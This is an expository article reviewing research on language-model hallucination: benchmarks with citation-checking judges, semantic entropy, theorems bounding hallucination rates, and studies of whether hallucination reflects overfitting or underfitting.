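The company Vectara runs a simpler test in which models summarize documents and a trained classifier looks for unsupported statements. Voss, not the most reliable source, gives the July 2026 hallucination rates as 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4. The older model did better, so general ability and faithfulness don't always improve together.

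Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true and relevant fact has failed to stay within the document as instructed, but it doesn't necessarily tend to make things up. Still, a lawyer summarizing a contract may find that addition as unwelcome as a fabricated one.

### Conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be closer to ordinary use and harder than the earlier tests. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. The prompt tells the model to support its factual claims with citations, and another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. For law, research and medicine, the automatic judge then works through four steps:

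1. It extracts claims that come with a source.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when it has enough.
3. It downloads pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source is correct, and separately whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

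The fourth step makes the test strict because a true claim can fail if the model cites the wrong paper for it. HalluHard therefore doesn't measure how many claims are false.

The next table shows hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
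| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages considerably, although it made GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so adding a tool can halve the hallucination rate without any change in training.

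Search mainly improves the references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the source didn't support remained common, at 51.6% and 29.5%. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited a real paper without reading it.

The averages also mix two units. For programming, Fan and colleagues count a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains one invented package, import or function call, so longer answers are more likely to be counted. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of answers with twelve claims would contain at least one error.

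Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. In the legal conversations, hallucination rates rose with each turn, and 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. In the programming conversations, rates fell because users' follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to fixing one function.

More reasoning reduced hallucination in some models but not others. On law, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, which creates more chances for error. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones.

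### When the grader is wrong

Nearly all of these tests use one language model to grade another. To check their grading model, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students grade more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
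| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The students' agreed verdict was the standard for judging both automatic graders. SAFE did worse on content, probably because it reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns. It may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a footnote or a table, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

Grading errors matter most when hallucinations are rare, so a grader good enough to compare models that hallucinate often can be useless for models that rarely do. Suppose a grader misjudges 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones. If half of a model's claims are false, the errors cancel and the measured rate is still 50%. If only 2% are false, the true claims wrongly flagged far outnumber the false claims missed, and the measured rate is 13.5%.

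Unlike random errors, a judge's bias does not affect all models alike. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) found that models' tendency to prefer their own output when they act as judges has grown stronger since researchers first described it. HalluHard's judge, GPT-5-mini, is an OpenAI model that grades OpenAI models among others. Checking claims against retrieved documents leaves less room for favouritism than rating style does, but ten human-graded answers are too few to rule it out.

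### Disagreement among samples

A user who asks a new question has no reference answer to check the model's response against. Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, instead estimates the model's uncertainty by measuring how much its answers vary in meaning when it is given the same question several times.

The program asks the model the same question several times, for instance ten, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other, so "1912" and "She was born in 1912" belong together. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups:

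semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If all ten answers mean 1912, the entropy is 0. If five mean 1912, three mean 1915 and two mean 1921, it is about 1.03, which suggests that the model hasn't learned the year. Grouping matters because without it, ten different phrasings of "1912" would have an entropy of 2.30, the same as ten different years.

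Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. For long texts, they split the text into claims, wrote questions about each claim and had the model answer those questions repeatedly.

The method detects confabulation in the narrow sense. If a model has learned a myth and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. It can give a false alarm when a question has several right answers. It also takes more compute than generating a single answer, because it needs several samples per question.

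### Invented references and what has faded

Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, studied how long findings about language models stay true. They took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how much of the original effect remained. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the effect remained, and 34% had weakened. 16% had persisted, and 6% had grown stronger.

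In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) lists invented references among its expired findings and describes the rate in the leading models as at or near zero. The "expired" label alone is a weaker claim, because it would still allow a rate of about 11%, a fifth of the original. It also describes the overall trend, so individual models can still do badly. Invented software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects have weakened but not expired.

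This is compatible with the many bad references that HalluHard found. In its research questions, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a bad reference, but Opus 4.5 is an older model, it was working without search, and half the questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A model asked for a short literature review can choose works it knows well, while a narrow question may have only one suitable source.

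Invented references can also spread in papers even as the newest models stop producing them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations to works that don't exist. The people who wrote those papers used models from 2025 or earlier, and many people use cheaper models than the best ones available. Even a low error rate produces many invented references across millions of citations, and Yin found that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of them.

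The choice of questions also affects how often a model appears to hallucinate. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. The same model would therefore look more cautious on a test about made-up works than on one about obscure real works.

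The 1% and 97% figures for the GPT-5 family come from very different evaluations. The 1% is for claims about well-documented topics, where a claim passes if a search supports it. The 97% is for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, answering HalluHard's research questions without search, where a claim passes only if the model also cites a correct source that supports it.

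## Would a language model hallucinate however it was trained?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every training method, including those no one has tried. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that has learned to predict its training text well must make certain errors, even if the text contains none. The proof doesn't involve layers or backpropagation, and it involves the optimizer at only one point.

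The result can't hold for every model. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free text. But both are very bad at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining.

### From generating to classifying

The proof uses the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Let |V| be the number of valid statements on some subject and |E| the number of plausible errors. The training text contains only valid statements, some more often than others. As before, the model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors.

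The same model can serve as a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. (A model that produced nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each one exactly this probability.) Kalai and colleagues prove that:

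model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability of more than 1/|E|. So the model's total probability of generating accepted errors is at least twice the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong by accepting them.

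It can also fail by rejecting valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up a share r of real text, and therefore r/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model generates statements below the threshold with probability at least r − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must come from errors. Adding the two kinds of failure gives the bound.

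For example, suppose there are 1,000 errors and ten valid statements, each of which makes up 10% of real text. A model has learned eight of the ten. It has also learned, from how often new statements appeared during training, that the other 20% of text is statements it hasn't seen. It gives each known statement 10% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 1,002 unseen ones. With a threshold of 0.1%, the classifier accepts the eight known statements and rejects everything else, so it is wrong on 10% of the test. The bound is 2 × 10% − 1% − 0 = 19%, and the model's actual error rate is just under 20%.

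### Where the optimizer comes in

This model could avoid its errors by giving all its probability to the eight statements it has learned. But its cross-entropy loss would then be high, as the next table shows for the same example.

| Probability on the eight known statements | Error rate | δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 3.55 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.18 | 3.84 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

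The more cautious model makes a tenth as many errors but has a higher loss, because it gives too little probability to the two valid statements it hasn't learned. The last model gives them zero probability, so its loss is infinite.

Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to s equals δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

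Any procedure that minimized cross-entropy well would produce a calibrated model, whether or not it used gradient descent. A network trained in separate blocks would probably be close to calibrated too if its last block used this loss. There is also some evidence that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that reinforcement learning weakened the match. This is a different kind of calibration from the one δ measures, though, because it concerns the choice among four given answers.

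A small δ does not mean that a model is good. A model that gives every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero, but nearly everything it produces is wrong.

Predicting one word at a time doesn't cause hallucination either. Multiplying a model's next-word probabilities gives its probability for a whole text, and any distribution over whole texts can be broken down into next-word probabilities. The two descriptions are statistically equivalent, although one may be easier to compute.

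### Birthdays

The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict someone else's.

If a person's birthday never occurs in the training data, the model's output can't depend on the true date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts a share q of the 365 dates. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with probability q. Averaged over these two cases, it is wrong half the time, whatever the training method. Its errors about such people therefore occur with half the probability that a question concerns one of them, and doubling this gives the full probability.

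Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability from the training data alone. Suppose four of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. An example removed at random is new to the remaining nine only if it is about one of the three people who appear once, which happens in 3 of 10 cases. The share of examples that occur exactly once, here 30%, therefore estimates how often the next example will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

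For N training examples, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this version, |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 comes from the two valid answers to each question, the true date and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound depends heavily on the amount of data.

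| Training examples | Bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | below zero |
| 1 million | about 8% |
| 100 million | about 18% |
| 10 billion | about 19% |

The term with √N is a margin for sampling error. With few examples, it is so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing, but this doesn't mean that models hallucinate less when they have less data.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that errs at most about 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples. It stores every date in its training data, picks a random date for everyone else, and abstains as often as real text does. This requires only a lookup table and a random number generator, so the method reaches the predicted error rate without a neural network or gradients.

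Abstaining doesn't keep a base model from hallucinating, because calibration makes it output "I don't know" only about as often as its training text does, and people who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write that down.

### Errors of poor models

Models also make errors about facts that do follow a pattern, if they are too simple to capture it. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s used counts to predict each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example "She lost it and was completely out of ...", which should end in "her mind", and the same sentence with "He", which should end in "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of" in both cases, so it must give both sentences the same ending probabilities. Whether it picks "her" or "his", the word is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so the model is wrong half the time on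 average, however much data it is trained on.

In a more recent case, the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't see the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word and correctly finds one D. Both are deep networks trained with gradients, so that can't explain why only V3 fails.

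Kalai and colleagues list other causes long familiar from classification, such as errors in the training text, questions unlike the training data, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. For example, a model can't work out the content of a well-encrypted message, so it has to abstain or guess.

### Facts that appear once

The singleton bound extends an earlier theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covers a model that generates text without a prompt. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one claim, that the training text has no errors, and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus a miscalibration term and two corrections that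 are usually small.

Their example is a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Millions of such posts exist, and many report something that no other page mentions. If half of them did (a guess for illustration), a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

The theorem also depends on the regularity assumption that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. Real facts are often more predictable. For example, a person may eat at the same place every day, and a model that learned such habits would hallucinate less.

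Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data or follow rules. Such facts include arithmetic and most references to publications, since even an obscure paper usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' websites. Queen and Zou found that leading models have almost stopped inventing references, which fits this prediction well.

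A badly calibrated model could satisfy both theorems without hallucinating, but Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose a million plausible statements don't appear in the training data, 1,000 of them are true, and nothing distinguishes the true ones. Any new statement then has a 0.1% chance of being true, so a model with an innovation rate of 10% hallucinates about 9.99% of the time on average, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem if the model still gives probability to statements outside that data.

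But this result depends heavily on the same regularity assumption. A model that has read the latitudes of Paris and Madrid can correctly infer, without guessing, that Paris lies further north, even if this appears nowhere in its training data. The theorem applies to facts such as people's lunches and birthdays, but not to conclusions that a model can infer.

### An argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a bolder claim. It defines hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth" function, which gives the one correct answer to every possible question. It then uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument to construct a ground truth function that every model on a list fails to match. A list of three models is enough to show how the argument works.

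| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The ground truth reverses the answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models if a program can generate the list. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, as all current language models do, at every stage of its training. A refined version makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions, because the ground truth differs from the answers of one more model with each question. On question 5, for example, it differs from the answers of the first five models.

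The proof is sound, but it has little to do with the hallucinations people complain about. It constructs a ground truth specifically to make the models fail, and that ground truth may concern questions nobody would ask. Infinitely many wrong answers can also be very rare in practice. If a model failed only on questions longer than a million words, it would have infinitely many failures, but hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds with a similar argument.

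The argument also applies to every computer program that has to answer all questions, so it isn't evidence against any one training method. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem for models in general doesn't apply to a system that can consult a database or other outside knowledge.

### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved a more hopeful result in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In their setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and the learner knows only that the true language is on a given list, which may be infinite. An adversary reveals valid strings one at a time. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings that it hasn't seen. A learner can do this for any countable list, even though it often can't identify the true language.

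*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the algorithm. At each step, it keeps languages that contain every string seen so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. It then picks a new string from a language far down the chain. After enough examples, the true language is in the chain and every language below it is a subset of it, so strings from those languages also belong to the true language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that if the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough, whichever language is the true one.

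This caution makes the algorithm leave out more and more valid strings. For example, suppose a list contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. If a learner has seen 1 to 6 and 8 to 10, then 7 may be invalid, or it may not have come up yet. A cautious learner can give only numbers above the largest number it has seen. Eventually the largest number it has seen exceeds the missing one, and every answer after that is valid, but the learner never says 7, even if 7 is valid. A learner that must cover every valid number has to include 7 and will be wrong if 7 is the missing number.

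Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of languages, no generator in a large class can be both fully valid and fully broad, however much data it receives. This class includes generators that predict one token at a time.

"Fully" is a demanding standard. In the example, a learner could produce every unseen number except the smallest. Its output would eventually be valid and omit at most one valid number, but the learner would still fail the test of breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) therefore studies intermediate cases. For every rate of hallucination, it constructs a collection of languages that a learner can generate at that rate but not at any lower one. It finds similar limits for each combination of hallucination rate and breadth. These results tell us little about how much computing power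 a learner would need, because the theory allows an unlimited amount.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list if the training data include examples marked as invalid. In the example, 7 would eventually appear, marked as either valid or invalid. Ordinary pretraining text has no such labels, so on this account it lacks information about what is false, and computing the weight updates differently wouldn't supply that information.

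### Too little memory

All these arguments concern what a model can't know from its data. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) instead assume perfect data and optimal training, and count every statement outside the training data as false. The model then only has to recognize the facts it has read, but they find that it still hallucinates when it has limited memory for storing them.

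They compare it to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether an item belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter never rejects a stored item, but it sometimes accepts one that was never stored. When facts are rare among plausible statements, a memory that accepts every fact and a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. This minimum is about 6.6 bits when ε is 1%, and it rises by one bit each time ε is halved.

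Even if the memory accepts only a small share of false statements, it can accept a large number of them. With seven bits per fact, it accepts about 1 in 128. Given 1,000 facts and a million plausible falsehoods, it would accept around 7,800 falsehoods, nearly eight for every fact.

A model could save memory by forgetting facts instead. If it rejects 20% of them, the memory needed to keep ε at 1% drops from 6.6 to about 4.6 bits per fact. But Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimizes cross-entropy by staying confident about all the facts and equally confident about some of the falsehoods. Small Transformers trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger language models fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real book ISBNs.

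This explains confident errors about facts the model has read, which the singleton bound doesn't cover. The shortage of memory would affect any method of storage. An outside database relieves it, because the facts no longer have to fit in the weights.

### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model need not hallucinate. Their example is a system with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to anything the table and calculator can't answer. If the table is correct, the system never hallucinates.

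It doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because it lacks something each one requires. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, since people write about far more than its table contains. It makes no new claims except calculations, which follow rules. It also has very little breadth, and its developers can keep the table small enough to store exactly.

Such a system is of little use to someone who asks about anything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore argues that the real question is coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer while guaranteeing that it never gives a wrong answer. The theorems show that high coverage is hard to combine with such a guarantee, but not that a model must guess when it could abstain. Whether developers reward abstention depends partly on how benchmarks grade it.

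### Hallucinations from counting

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on bigram models, which learn without gradients by counting how often one item follows another. The training data were 10,000 facts about films, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To generate a new fact, the model picks a first item and then chooses each later item according to the counts for the one before it. Any combination that doesn't match a real film is a hallucination.

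Miao and Kearns varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the bound.

So hallucination doesn't require end-to-end training, or even a neural network. The experiment is a less clean test of the singleton theorem, because a bigram model is also a poor model. It predicts each item only from the one before, so after the genre it may give the year of some other drama. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but followed the same pattern.

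They then made the models less calibrated. Adding one extra count for about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, although the share of facts that appeared once stayed the same. The extra counts made the models assign higher probability to some of the facts they had seen, so they generated unfamiliar combinations less often.

The pair also fine-tuned four small neural language models on invented biographies. Rarer facts again led to more hallucination. In the smallest model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level instead of slowly improving, as it did without the repetition.

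The remedy is unreliable. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. The models may also become biased towards whatever facts the developer repeated. Still, the experiments changed how much the models hallucinated by changing only the data, while the network still learned by gradient descent on the same kind of loss.

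### Recurrent models and Transformers

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model's architecture affects hallucination. A Transformer can access every earlier token, while a recurrent model must compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine the two designs. The study compared all three kinds, with up to 70 billion weights, on 20 tasks related to hallucination.

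Overall, no kind of model hallucinated more than the others, but the kinds differed greatly on individual tasks. PopQA tests knowledge of little-known facts. MemoTrap requires the model to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending, so a model that recites the usual one fails. Higher scores are better on both.

| Recurrent or hybrid model, with a similar Transformer | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
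| FalconMamba, with Falcon | 0.7 and 17.5 | 58.8 and 38.9 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B, with Gemma 2 2B | 7.6 and 13.6 | 53.7 and 42.7 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B, with Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 and 18.2 | 43.4 and 34.4 |

The Transformers recalled more rare facts, and the other models followed the instructions more closely. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent layers store less of the training text word for word, which would explain both results. But the paired models also differed in training, so the architecture may not be the only cause. PopQA scoring also doesn't separate false answers from abstentions, and it requires an exact match, so part of the gap may come from how the models phrased their answers.

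Because developers trained all these models with gradients, the comparison can't test whether gradient training causes hallucination. It does show that the architecture can shift errors from one kind to another without changing the overall rate much.

### What this means for gradient training

Models that only count word pairs also hallucinate, so gradient training cannot be the only cause of hallucination. The singleton bound also holds for any algorithm that learns from the same examples, and a lookup table that guesses at random nearly reaches it.

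Gradient descent contributes somewhat to hallucination because it is good at minimizing cross-entropy, and low cross-entropy pushes a base model to spread some probability over claims it can't check. But that pressure comes from the loss, so another optimizer that minimized it equally well would have the same effect. A model trained with a less successful optimizer wouldn't necessarily hallucinate less. A larger δ lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, but the actual rate may stay the same or rise, as it would in a half-trained model that hasn't yet learned the common facts.

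The theorems give only a minimum hallucination rate, so end-to-end training could still produce more hallucinations than another method. If the singleton rate is 20%, for example, a calibrated model that gets 21% of birthdays wrong and one that gets 60% wrong both satisfy the bound. Only a comparison of the methods on the same data could rule out that end-to-end training does worse.

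## Is hallucination a form of overfitting or underfitting?

Researchers have described hallucination both as overfitting and as underfitting, and each diagnosis fits some cases. Developers could reduce hallucination caused by overfitting with more data, stronger regularization or shorter training, but they would need larger models and longer training if the cause were underfitting. Neither diagnosis fits a guess about a fact that the training data don't contain, since the singleton bound applies even to a model that fits its training text well and predicts new text as well as possible.

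### How a model learns facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies used new wordings, so a model could do well only if it had learned the facts themselves. Learning went through three phases:

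1. The model learned how common each answer was overall, for example what share of people came from Shanghai.
2. Its loss then stopped falling, at the level of an ideal model that knows these shares but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number.
3. It gradually learned which attributes belonged to which person.

Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau occurs because the network must first learn to carry information from the person's name to the position where it predicts the answer. Until its attention layers do this, the gradient from a wrong answer goes mostly to irrelevant words. When the researchers gave an untrained network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The gradient is therefore misdirected rather than vanishing, and ordinary end-to-end training eventually corrects it. Training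 first on facts about a smaller group of people also shortened the plateau, and the model had learned more facts by the end.

The model began making confident errors soon after the plateau, as it began to learn real facts. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Its loss on them rose above that of a model with no information about them, because it put too much probability on arbitrary answers, although it was less confident about them than about people it had learned. For example, suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model with no information about a person should give each place a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it puts 50% on one arbitrary place and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 5.2.

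Whether this is overfitting depends on the test. As the model learned the training set, its predictions got worse for people who weren't in it, which is overfitting, but got better for new sentences about people who were. The training data also did little to teach the model to make cautious predictions about unfamiliar people, because each person appeared about 32 times, by a rough calculation. Real text mentions many people only once, so a large base model may get more training on unfamiliar people.

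### Fine-tuning on new facts

The best evidence that hallucination can be overfitting comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer correctly, they had it answer each one 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

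The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had fitted all the facts, and including the unknown ones lowered its accuracy. The last two columns below cover test facts that the base model had got right with every prompt.

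| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture (36% unknown) | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Facts the model knew less reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |

The harm also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company.

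Gekhman and colleagues call this overfitting, and it matches the definition. But the new facts were true, so the model wasn't fitting noise. In another experiment, half the training facts were unknown to the model, and the researchers replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Long training did little harm when the training answers matched what the model knew. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. With the original answers, it never abstained, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. After 50 passes, the model was therefore wrong on about 21% of all questions with the replacements and 61% with the original answers, and right on 34% and 39%, respectively.

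Gekhman and colleagues think the harm arises because the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. As another explanation, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Zucchet and colleagues found evidence that new facts overwrite old ones. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, its knowledge of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns hardly changed. A network with a single hidden layer showed the same behavior when it learned arbitrary pairs, so the damage doesn't require a deep network.

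The two studies differ on when the model lost old knowledge. PaLM 2-S lost little until it had fitted the new facts, while the small model lost much before it had learned many of them. Each study used one main kind of model, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

### Memorized sentences in translation

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) also found a link between memorization and hallucination. They trained ten German–English translation models, each on a different random part of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. They counted a pair as memorized if the models trained on it translated it much better than the models not trained on it.

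The researchers then put each of 30 common words in front of each sentence and had a model translate it again. For 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, at least one of these words produced a translation with almost nothing in common with the earlier one. This happened for only one of 100 other sentences picked at random. But the gap depends on how memorization is measured. When only exact matches with the reference translation counted, the numbers were 8 and 4.

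A model that translates a sentence well but fails when someone adds one word seems to have overfitted to that sentence. But memorization doesn't always make predictions worse. Raunak and colleagues build on Vitaly Feldman's theory that memorizing rare examples can help a model with similar rare cases.

Hallucinations on unaltered sentences had a different cause, which was mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. When the researchers added 21,000 such pairs, the German–English model gave unrelated translations for 7 of 21 test sentences, up from none. Its score on the regular test set barely changed, at 33.75 compared with 33.65 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model can therefore hallucinate more without the rise in overall test error that normally reveals overfitting.

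Another set of bad data paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated translations. The model then translated 76% of those sentences into loops of repeated phrases. This is closer to underfitting, since no single translation could match all 1,000.

### Facts learned too loosely

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* that models hallucinate because they haven't learned facts thoroughly enough. They all worked for Lamini, and the paper presents the company's product.

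Li and colleagues blame hallucination on the usual practice of training on each text only once. This left the language model Llama 2 7B with a loss of about 1.75 per token, which means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of 17%. Spreading the probability makes sense where several words would do, but where the answer is a date or a product number, it gives some of the probability to similar but wrong answers. Li and colleagues reserve the word "underfit" for models with a high loss on everything. But a model that was trained on a fact and can't reproduce it has failed to fit that part of its training data.

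In their main experiment, they replaced the answers to a set of questions with random 32-character strings. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these strings by training a small set of added weights while keeping the original weights fixed. After about 100 passes through the data, the loss was close to zero, and the model still gave sensible answers to most of the unrelated questions shown in the paper.

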